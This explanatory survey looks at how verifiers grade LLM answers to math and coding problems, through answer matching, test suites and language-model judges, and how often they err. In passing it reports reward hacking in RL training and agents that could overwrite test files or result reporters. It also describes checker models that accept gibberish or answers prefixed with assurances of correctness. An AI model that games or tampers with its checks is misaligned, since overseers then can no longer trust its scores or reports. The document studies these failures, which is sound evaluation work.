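# Verifiers for LLM reasoning: answer matching, unit tests and the scores they produce

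## What a verifier does and how its errors are counted

A verifier, or checker, is a program or model that marks a large language model's response as right or wrong. For a math problem, it usually compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it usually runs the code against a set of tests. Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems), to pick one response out of many, and to train models. A mistake in the verifier affects each of these uses. For example, a checker that passes broken programs inflates benchmark scores and, in training, rewards the model for writing broken code.

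A verifier is a function V(x, y, y\*) that takes a problem x, a response y and a reference y\*, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses this definition. The reference can be an answer key, a test suite, or a formal statement that a proof must establish. Some verifiers use no reference. In the experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives only the problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, and ends with the word "correct" or "incorrect". Other verifiers return a score between 0 and 1, which is converted to a verdict by a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong responses but also rejects more right ones.

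### Two problems and their checks

The first example comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat? The answer key gives 6.

A common way to check answers to such problems is answer matching, which extracts the final answer from the response and tests whether it equals the reference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, takes the last number in the response as the final answer. Four invented responses show how that rule behaves.

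| Response | Extracted number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | accept |
| 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | reject |
| Correct working, ending "so there are six cookies for each of the 16" | 16 | reject |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | accept |

The first two verdicts are right. The third rejects a correct response because of its wording, and the fourth accepts a calculation unrelated to the problem.

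The programming example comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The task is to return the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. The problem statement gives three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should return 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should return 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should return 0. Suppose these three are the whole test suite, and the verifier accepts a program only if it passes all of them. A program that adds up the even positions and forgets to test for oddness passes the first two, returns 54 on the third, and so fails. The following program passes all three:

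```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 0:
            break
        total += lst[i]
    return total
```

The program is still wrong. The loop should skip an even number and continue, but the `break` ends it. For [2, 1, 3], the program returns 0 instead of 3. No list in the suite has an odd number in an even position after an even number, so the suite cannot expose the bug.

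### Three uses of a verdict

The oldest use of a verifier is grading. An evaluator runs the model on every problem and reports the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct, averaged over the problems. Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N sampled responses is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that coverage is also the score a system would get if an all-knowing judge picked its best sample, and that real users have no such judge.

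At test time, when a trained model is answering questions, a verifier can stand in for that judge. In best-of-N, the system samples N responses and submits the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, it draws responses one after another until the verifier accepts one. Both methods involve two verifiers, a selector that chooses the response and a grader that later scores it, and the two need to be different. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and graded them with a much larger suite. They note that if the original tests had also done the grading, every wrong program that passed selection would have counted as a success.

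The third use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a reward for each response the verifier accepts and nothing for each one it rejects. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model writes 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. It makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The algorithm has no other information about correctness, so it reinforces a wrongly accepted response as strongly as a rightly accepted one.

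### History

The word "verifier" first had a narrower meaning in this literature. Cobbe and colleagues used it for a second language model trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by its final answer alone. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem, ranked them with the verifier and returned the top one. On GSM8K this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The method used two checkers, because the verifier learned from labels produced by answer matching. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions with flawed reasoning would reach the right answer and so be wrongly labelled correct.

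HumanEval appeared in the same year and made test suites the usual way to grade generated code. Earlier work had often scored a program by how similar its text was to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, and showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

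*Tulu 3* named RLVR in 2024 and describes it as a simplified form of existing methods. Its recipe replaced the learned reward model used in earlier methods, a network that predicts human preferences, with a fixed function that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI then used such rewards at large scale, matching boxed final answers in mathematics and running test cases for code. During training, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, large-scale training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Newer models score much higher, but these checking methods remain in use.

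### Verdicts and intended correctness

Intended correctness is whether a response is right in the sense the evaluator cares about. A verifier's verdict is evidence of intended correctness but can differ from it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) showed this by adding many more tests to HumanEval. Pass@1 dropped for nearly all the models it evaluated, by up to 19.3%, although only the tests had changed.

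What counts as correct depends partly on what the evaluator wants to measure. The verifier was right to accept the response "4 + 2 = 6" if only the number matters, but wrong if the reasoning must also be sound. A study of verifier errors therefore has to define correctness first and then choose a stricter check, such as human readers or a larger test suite, to stand in for the truth. That check can also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues treat any program that passes the extended tests as correct, and they acknowledge that the true error is larger than they report if some of those programs are incorrect.

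Gupta and Joshi locate four points at which errors enter.

The reference answer may be wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for each of 128 GSM8K problems. Only one problem had no accepted response, and its reference answer was wrong.

The extraction step may pick out the wrong text, or nothing, as with the "16" in the cookie example. Responses without a clear final answer can be handled in different ways. Lu and colleagues discard any output that lacks a boxed answer, whereas a benchmark might count it as wrong.

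The comparison or test can give the wrong result even when the reference and the extraction are correct. A checker that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The three-example test suite above has the same kind of error, because its expected outputs are all correct but it has too few examples.

A model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands, may be able to change the test files or the program that reports the result. The verifier's verdict is then no evidence of whether the model solved the task. The remedy is to keep the check where the model cannot modify it, because better answer keys and additional tests do not help if the model can overwrite them.

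### Counting the errors

A verdict and the truth can combine in four ways. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 60 are correct, and a verifier produces these counts:

| | Correct response | Wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 54 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 58 |
| Verifier rejects | 6 (false negatives) | 36 (true negatives) | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

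The true positive rate, t, also called recall, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts (54 of 60, or 90%). The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong responses that it accepts (4 of 40, or 10%). Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct (54 of 58, or about 93%).

The first two rates each look down one column of the table, so the mix of right and wrong responses does not enter into them. Precision looks along a row and depends on that mix. Suppose the same verifier, with t still at 90% and f at 10%, checks 100 responses to easy problems and 100 to hard ones:

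| Problems | Correct responses | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 81 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Medium (as above) | 60 | 54 | 4 | 93.1% |
| Hard | 10 | 9 | 9 | 50.0% |

An accepted response is almost certainly right on the easy problems but right only half the time on the hard ones, because the hard set has 90 wrong responses that the verifier could mistakenly accept and the easy set has only 10. Pooling the two sets gives a precision of 90%, which is too low for the easy problems and far too high for the hard ones.

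If p is the share of responses that are correct, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula:

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

*Odds Law* (2026) puts the same relation in a form that is easier to calculate mentally. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. The odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1 on the easy problems and from 1:9 to 1:1 on the hard ones. If t equals f, acceptance doesn't change the odds, however many responses the verifier rejects. Lu and colleagues note that in rejection sampling with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted response converges to the verifier's precision.

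The table holds t and f fixed across difficulty levels, but they can vary for real verifiers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy tasks than on hard ones. It also matters whether errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is independent of the problem and the response, given whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on some feature, such as the format of the answer. The cookie checker's error is systematic because it rejects every correct response that ends on a numeral other than the answer, such as the 16 in the example, however many times the model tries.

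### Two quantities with one name

Papers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Iyengar, Lu and colleagues, and Dorner and colleagues all use it for f, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is one minus precision and which statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the 100-response example, f is 10% and the false discovery rate is 6.9%. On the hard problems, they are 10% and 50%. Wang and colleagues also count a right answer with flawed reasoning as a false positive, so their numbers differ from most others in both the denominator and the definition of correctness.

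The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar computed f from the samples they released and found that it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but f is not the quantity Stroebl and colleagues measured, so both findings can be true. For example, suppose a weak and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and the tests never reject a correct one. The weak model writes 900 wrong programs and the tests accept 2% of them, so 18 wrong programs pass along with 100 correct ones. The strong model writes 100 wrong programs and the tests accept 30% of them, so 30 wrong programs pass along with 900 correct ones. The false positive rate is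 15 times higher for the strong model, but only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 15% for the weak one.

Brown and colleagues use "precision" loosely, to mean the general problem of finding the correct samples in a large collection rather than a ratio of counts.

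## Answer matching: when two answers count as the same

The answer to the cookie problem is a whole number, so a matcher only has to find that number. Many other problems have fractions, intervals, vectors or formulas as answers, which can each be written correctly in several ways. A matcher for such problems needs rules for when two notations mean the same thing. A missing rule causes false negatives, and an overly loose one causes false positives.

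### From response to verdict

Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting code in which `\frac{1}{2}` stands for one half. The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source matcher that several studies in this section use, divides the work into three steps:

1. Extraction. The program searches the response with a list of text patterns, from specific formats, such as an answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, to more general ones. If a pattern occurs several times, the program tries the last occurrence first. It keeps the first candidate that it can convert into a mathematical object.
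2. Normalisation and parsing. The program removes units, stray spaces and styling commands, repairs common malformations, and turns "x = 1" into 1 and "10%" into 0.1. A parser then converts the cleaned text into an object in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
3. Comparison. The program compares the two texts, then the structure of the two objects, which makes a + b equal to b + a. For numbers, it tests whether they agree within a set precision. For formulas, it subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities have rules of their own.

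Simpler matchers leave some of this out. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the matcher in Verl, a common training framework, as mainly string matching with no LaTeX parsing. Hugging Face considered the errors of older matchers serious enough to re-grade all 3,751 models ever submitted to its public leaderboard (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

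### Four ways to write one half

Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` and four responses give the correct final answers `1/2`, `0.5`, `\dfrac{1}{2}` (the same fraction in larger type) and `1/2.` (with the sentence's full stop attached). A hypothetical matcher has three normalisation rules. It deletes spaces, replaces `\dfrac` with `\frac`, and rewrites any text that consists of an integer, a slash and an integer as a `\frac`.

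| Final answer | Last number in the text | Raw text equals reference? | Equal after normalisation? | Equal as numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | 2 | no | yes | (already accepted) |
| `0.5` | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | 2 | no | yes | (already accepted) |
| `1/2.` | 2 | no | no | depends on the parser |

The last-number rule from the cookie example fails at the extraction step because it reduces three of the four answers to 2. Applying the same rule to the reference would make things worse, because the reference would also become 2 and the matcher would accept 3/2 and 7/2 but reject 0.5. Extracting the answer from a box avoids this problem because it keeps the whole expression.

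A matcher that compares only raw text rejects all four answers, because none equals the reference character by character. Normalisation makes `1/2` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` match, but the decimal needs the numeric stage. The slash rule doesn't apply to the answer with the full stop, because that answer no longer ends in an integer. Whether it matches at the numeric stage depends on the parser. Python reads "2." as 2.0, so evaluating the text gives 0.5 and the answer matches. A parser that allows nothing after the fraction returns an error, and the matcher rejects a correct answer that it would have accepted with one more normalisation rule.

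The symbolic stage handles answers that are not single numbers, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. It also introduces a new kind of false positive. If a problem asks for 17 × 23 and the response is "17 × 23", the difference from 391 simplifies to zero, so the matcher accepts the response even though it only repeats the question.

If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the response is the inequality 1 < x < 2, Hugging Face's Math-Verify rejects the response by default, although the two describe the same numbers. The problem may have asked the model to solve that inequality, and the model could then earn a reward by copying it from the question. Math-Verify does accept the interval as a response when the reference is the inequality. Whether two answers count as the same therefore depends partly on the question, which most rule-based matchers don't take as input.

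Users can also choose how strict the matcher is. For training rewards, the documentation recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators. This deliberately creates false negatives so that the model has to learn to write valid LaTeX. Another setting extracts the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The documentation advises against combining it with the others, because the program often picks up a stray "A" from the surrounding text.

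### Testing matchers with rewritten answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors on a large scale without human labelling. The method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning and submits the result to the matcher as a response. Any rejection is a false negative, because the two answers are equal by construction. The method also finds false positives by making changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and checking whether the matcher still accepts the answer.

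Xin assembled 4,990 reference answers. Most came from GSM8K and two other mathematics collections, and 2,000 were invented because notation for sets and intervals is rare in the real data. Xin then applied 43 rewrites in 14 categories and obtained 307,420 verdicts from four matchers. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, one extracting only LaTeX and the other only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third cleans up the text and compares strings. The fourth is a cascade that compares text, then numbers with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, and then formulas in SymPy.

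| Matcher | Accepted, categories it is designed for | Inputs that got a verdict | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

A perfect matcher would score 100%. Xin's figures, in the second column, span about 41 percentage points. Xin scored each matcher only on the categories it is designed to handle, so the tests were not quite the same, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. The string normaliser rejected every rewrite that involved sets or unreduced fractions, and its 95.2% excludes these 2,696 rejections. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes them. On that measure, the string normaliser and the cascade are almost level,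 and the plain-expression configuration falls further behind.

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so the choice of setting can make a large difference. Neither is the configuration Hugging Face recommends for model responses, which combines both kinds of extraction. Xin labels the LaTeX-only configuration the library's default, but according to the documentation the default is the combination.

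Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX-only configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression configuration. Both configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or line break follows. Earlier accounts blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but Xin concludes that simple text cleaning is enough to fix most of them.

The result depends on the mix of tests, though. Half of the 31,266 pairs are in the whitespace category. The LaTeX-only configuration failed on 37.2% of those and on 37.5% of the pairs with set notation, so the whitespace category had more failures only because it had 25 times as many pairs. The cleaning is still worth doing because it takes so little effort.

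**Rejections and missing verdicts.** The cascade accepted every pair on which it returned a verdict. Its parser failed on the other 12.7%, which included every pair with sets or unreduced fractions. A benchmark or training run usually counts a missing verdict as a rejection, so the model loses the point either way. But a parser failure calls for new grammar, not the new rule that would fix a failed comparison. An auditor also has to count the two separately, because otherwise a program that crashed on every input, and so never accepted a wrong answer, could be credited with a false positive rate of zero.

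**Numeric tolerance.** The cascade treats two numbers as equal if their difference, divided by the size of the reference, is at most 0.0001. For a reference of 10,000, the answer 10,001 is off by exactly that proportion, so the cascade accepts it. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% overall, but the error is systematic because it depends entirely on the size of the reference. The other three matchers rejected all 1,287 answers.

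The matcher described in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* uses a smaller default tolerance, one part in a billion, so it rejects an answer that is off by one for any number up to nearly a billion. But it also rejects 0.33333 for one third, which the looser tolerance accepts. Requiring exact equality for whole numbers and allowing a tolerance only for decimals would avoid both problems.

The audit shows which errors a matcher can make, but none of these percentages estimates its true positive rate on real responses, because that rate depends on what models write. Models do not add a full stop to half of their answers, and when a response ends with `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.`, the full stop is outside the box and extraction removes it. Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain the rewrites in equal proportions, and did not measure the effect on any model's score or training.

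### What a matcher rejects in practice

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based matcher common in training, which rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. They then gave these responses to two larger language models and counted a response as correct only if both judged it equivalent to the reference. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

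The 87,000 are over 38% of the rejected responses and less than 9% of all the responses the model wrote, though the paper's abstract describes the first figure as a share of model-generated responses. Neither figure is the false negative rate, which would divide the 87,000 by the number of correct responses.

Xu and colleagues sorted the wrongly rejected answers into seven categories:

| Category | Reference | Rejected response |
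|---|---|---|
| Formatting | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | πk | nπ |

Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation, whereas Xin found that stray punctuation was the most common. The two studies used different matchers and data, and also different methods. Xin's rewrites have to preserve meaning with certainty, which leaves little room for paraphrase, while real references include whole sentences. For example, the test set that Xu and colleagues built pairs "stopped" with "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and no list of algebraic rules will equate the two.

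Some of the examples are also open to dispute. The answer 85.71 is correct for 600/7 if the problem allows rounding and wrong if it asks for an exact value. Another example accepts 1.3% for 1.27%. The share of answers counted as wrongly rejected therefore depends partly on how strict the evaluator chooses to be.

To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It receives the problem, the reference answer and the response's final answer, and returns "True" or "False". Prime Verifier grades every response first, and TinyV re-examines only the rejected ones. In training, a model learns nothing from a problem if the matcher rejects every response to it, because all the rewards then equal the group's average. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about 50% of the problems, but according to the language-model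 judges, only about 35% of the problems had no correct response.

The models trained with TinyV scored higher on average, but most of the gain came from one benchmark:

| Starting model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
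| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

HardVerify-Math has 250 problems, which Xu and colleagues selected because matchers tend to reject correct answers to them. Across the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training problems also came from a set on which Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, which favours TinyV.

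The evaluation could also be biased against TinyV. Prime Verifier graded the three ordinary benchmarks, so if training with TinyV taught a model to write correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, its scores on those benchmarks would not reflect the improvement. The results support using a more tolerant checker where answers are hard to match, but they are much weaker evidence for using one on problems with plain numerical answers.

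### Answers outside mathematics

Rule-based matching works less well outside mathematics, where answers come with units, in sentences or as lists. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 230,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. They give examples of correct answers that a matcher based on Math-Verify rejects. In one, the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J and the response is 4.9 N·m, which is equal because a joule is a newton-metre. In another, the reference lists two pressures, 30.0 and 26.3 torr, and the response gives them in a sentence with one more decimal place.

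Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based matcher accepted 22.2% of them, while General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained to check answers, accepted 78.7%. The matcher's false negatives were most frequent for lists and free text. They also occurred in multiple-choice questions when a response gave the content of an option instead of its letter. General-Verifier's advantage was largest in physics and engineering and smaller in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice.

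These figures measure agreement on answers that another model had accepted. They don't measure false positives, so a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. General-Verifier also learned from Gemini's judgements, so it would tend to agree with Gemini even where Gemini is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested Math-Verify on the same collection of questions, with a different model writing the answers and GPT-4o as the judge, and found a recall of 47%, more than twice its recall in the first study. A matcher's recall on varied questions evidently depends a great deal on how the answering model phrases its answers and on which model judges them. Math-Verify still rejected more than half of the correct responses in both studies.

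The effect on training was modest by comparison. Ma and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each checker. The model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, when trained with General-Verifier and 58.1% when trained with the rules. General-Verifier also led by 0.4 to 1.5 points on three other measures. The rule-based run levelled off after about 60 steps while the other was still improving, so longer training might have widened the difference.

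### Rules and language models compared

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on the same responses. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and generated two responses per problem, for a total of 8,000 examples. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

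They first tested three rule-based matchers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision was about 99% or higher throughout, but recall was lower:

| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

LaTeX parsing explains most of the difference between Verl's string matching and the other two. None of the three counted π/4 and 45° as equal in a problem about angles, or "n choose 4" and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

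Recall also fell as the answering model became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve and whose answers tend to be complex. If they are right, a matcher that was adequate for one generation of models can limit the measured scores of the next, and it will understate the difference between weak and strong models.

A language model can handle such cases because it can convert units and work through the algebra. Huang and colleagues gave several models the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, about a sixth of which were correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training recovered 59% of these correct answers, with a precision of 79% (the share of the answers it accepted that were correct). Models trained for the task did better. General-Verifier recovered 86% with a precision of 90%. The 3-billion-parameter version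 of xVerify, a checker from another research group that returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, recovered 78% with the same precision.

Used alone, a small model can do worse than the rules. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted only 77% of the correct responses on DeepScaleR, because it "overthought" simple comparisons that a string match settles at once. Huang and colleagues therefore used a hybrid like TinyV's, in which the rules grade first and the model re-examines what they reject. The hybrid accepts a response if either part does. If t₁ and f₁ are the true and false positive rates of the rules, and t₂ and f₂ those of the model on the responses that the rules reject, then

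t = t₁ + (1 − t₁)·t₂

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)·f₂

On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify has a t₁ of 93.5%. The small reasoning model recovers half of the remainder, so the hybrid should reach 93.5% + 6.5% × 0.5, or about 96.8%. Huang and colleagues measured exactly that. Both rates can only rise, so the hybrid always has at least as many false positives as the rules alone. How good the exchange is depends on the model:

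| Checker | DeepScaleR, precision / recall | Skywork-OR1, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% / 93.5% | 98.8% / 87.7% |
| Small reasoning model alone | 97.9% / 77.4% | 94.8% / 72.1% |
| Math-Verify, then small reasoning model | 98.6% / 96.8% | 95.4% / 90.3% |
| Math-Verify, then xVerify-3B | 99.2% / 97.7% | 98.9% / 95.8% |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 99.4% / 98.7% | 98.0% / 97.6% |

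On Skywork-OR1, the small untrained model raised recall by 2.6 points but lowered precision by 3.4 points, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. xVerify and General-Verifier raised recall by 8 to 10 points with almost no loss of precision.

### Meaningless answers that models accept

A checker's precision on ordinary responses does not show how it treats unusual ones. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems from DeepScaleR and replaced the responses with 13 patterns of text that contained no answer. Some were a single symbol such as "{", some were gibberish, and some began with an assurance that the answer was correct. The table shows the share of responses that each checker accepted for four of the patterns.

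| Checker | Assurance before the answer | Explanation instead of an answer | Single symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model (1.5B) | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model, trained as a checker | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

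The most informative comparison is between General-Verifier and xVerify-3B, which have similar false positive rates on ordinary wrong answers but not on meaningless ones. About 7% of the DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. Combining that share with each checker's precision and recall, the odds rule from the previous section gives both a false positive rate of roughly 1% on ordinary wrong answers. On meaningless answers, xVerify-3B stays near 1%, while General-Verifier accepts between 6% and 28%. The ordinary test results alone would give an evaluator no reason to expect this difference.

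Huang and colleagues suggest that checkers which write out their reasoning are easier to mislead, because a phrase in the response can steer that reasoning before the verdict. xVerify gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. This explanation is plausible, but the two checkers also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning. Larger size helped but didn't always protect a model. Qwen2.5-72B was hard to fool, whereas a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 37.8% of the explanations.

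The hybrid doesn't prevent this, because the matcher rejects "{" and passes it to the model, whose verdict stands. This matters little in ordinary grading, since few models answer a problem with a bracket, but during training a model that happens to output a symbol the checker accepts is rewarded for it. This happened in one of Huang and colleagues' runs, which used a small model they had trained as a checker.

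### What a change of checker costs

Rules take little compute, give the same verdict every time, and can be corrected one line at a time. Huang and colleagues recommend them wherever both precision and recall are high, as they are for problems with short numerical answers. Elsewhere they recommend the hybrid, preferably with a model that returns a verdict directly. In their training experiments on DeepScaleR, adding the small reasoning model to Math-Verify raised the average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%. On the questions from General-Reasoner's collection, where the rules miss more correct answers, the gain from a hybrid was 3.6 points.

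The compute a checker needs depends mostly on how much it writes. The hybrid with the reasoning model took 25.7% more training time than the rules alone, while TinyV, which writes one word, added 6%. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that analyses each answer first. It produced similar results, but the training run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. A checker that reasons may also be less repeatable. Huang and colleagues ran theirs with random sampling to prevent repetitive output, so the same answer can pass once and fail the next time.

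A grader from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, reverses the order of the two parts. It asks a language model first and uses extraction and normalisation only as a fallback. This loses the hybrid's main advantage, since the rules no longer settle the easy cases with little compute and almost no errors.

Some developers avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answers are easy to match. Xu and colleagues tried this by training a model on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, most of which have plain numerical answers. That model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. A model trained with the same rule-based checker on problems whose answers were harder to match scored 58.6%, even though the checker rejected many of its correct answers. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so the format of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

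## What a matching answer leaves unchecked

Even a matcher that always compared answers correctly would make mistakes. A model can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, or guess it when only a few answers are plausible. The answer key can also be wrong, or list only one of several right answers, and the matcher then rejects correct responses.

### Right answers from wrong working

One problem in the study by Wang and colleagues is to find b in the continued fraction ∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), where a, b, c and so on are positive whole numbers. The model correctly works out that b is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but it calculates this sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. Both numbers have the whole-number part 3, so the model's answer is correct and the matcher accepts it. If the task had been to find c, the same error would have produced 3 instead of 1.

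Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 problems from MATH (high-school competitions), 90 from the American competition AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH (olympiad level). Annotators read the accepted solutions step by step and marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, contained a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept or the problem. They could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they did not count mistakes that the model corrected itself. Deciding which errors were minor took some judgement, since the wrong value in the cube-root example did not affect the answer either.

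Exact figures are available for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 90 AIME problems, with a reward model choosing the best of 256 solutions to each. The matcher accepted 27.8% of the first model's answers, and 16.0% of those had flawed solutions. For the second model, which was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, the figures were 30.0% and 25.9%. These percentages correspond to 4 flawed solutions out of 25 for the first model and 7 out of 27 for the second, so the second model had two more accepted answers but one fewer sound solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward which ignores the intermediate steps may explain the higher flawed share, but a difference of three solutions is weak evidence for that.

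Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether the matcher or the annotators judged the solutions, but the gap between their counts persisted. The share of flawed solutions was also larger on harder problems. Coverage was affected most, because one flawed solution with the right answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. By the matcher's count, coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy, but the difference shrank when the annotators judged the solutions, so much of the apparent room for a better selector came from right answers with flawed working.

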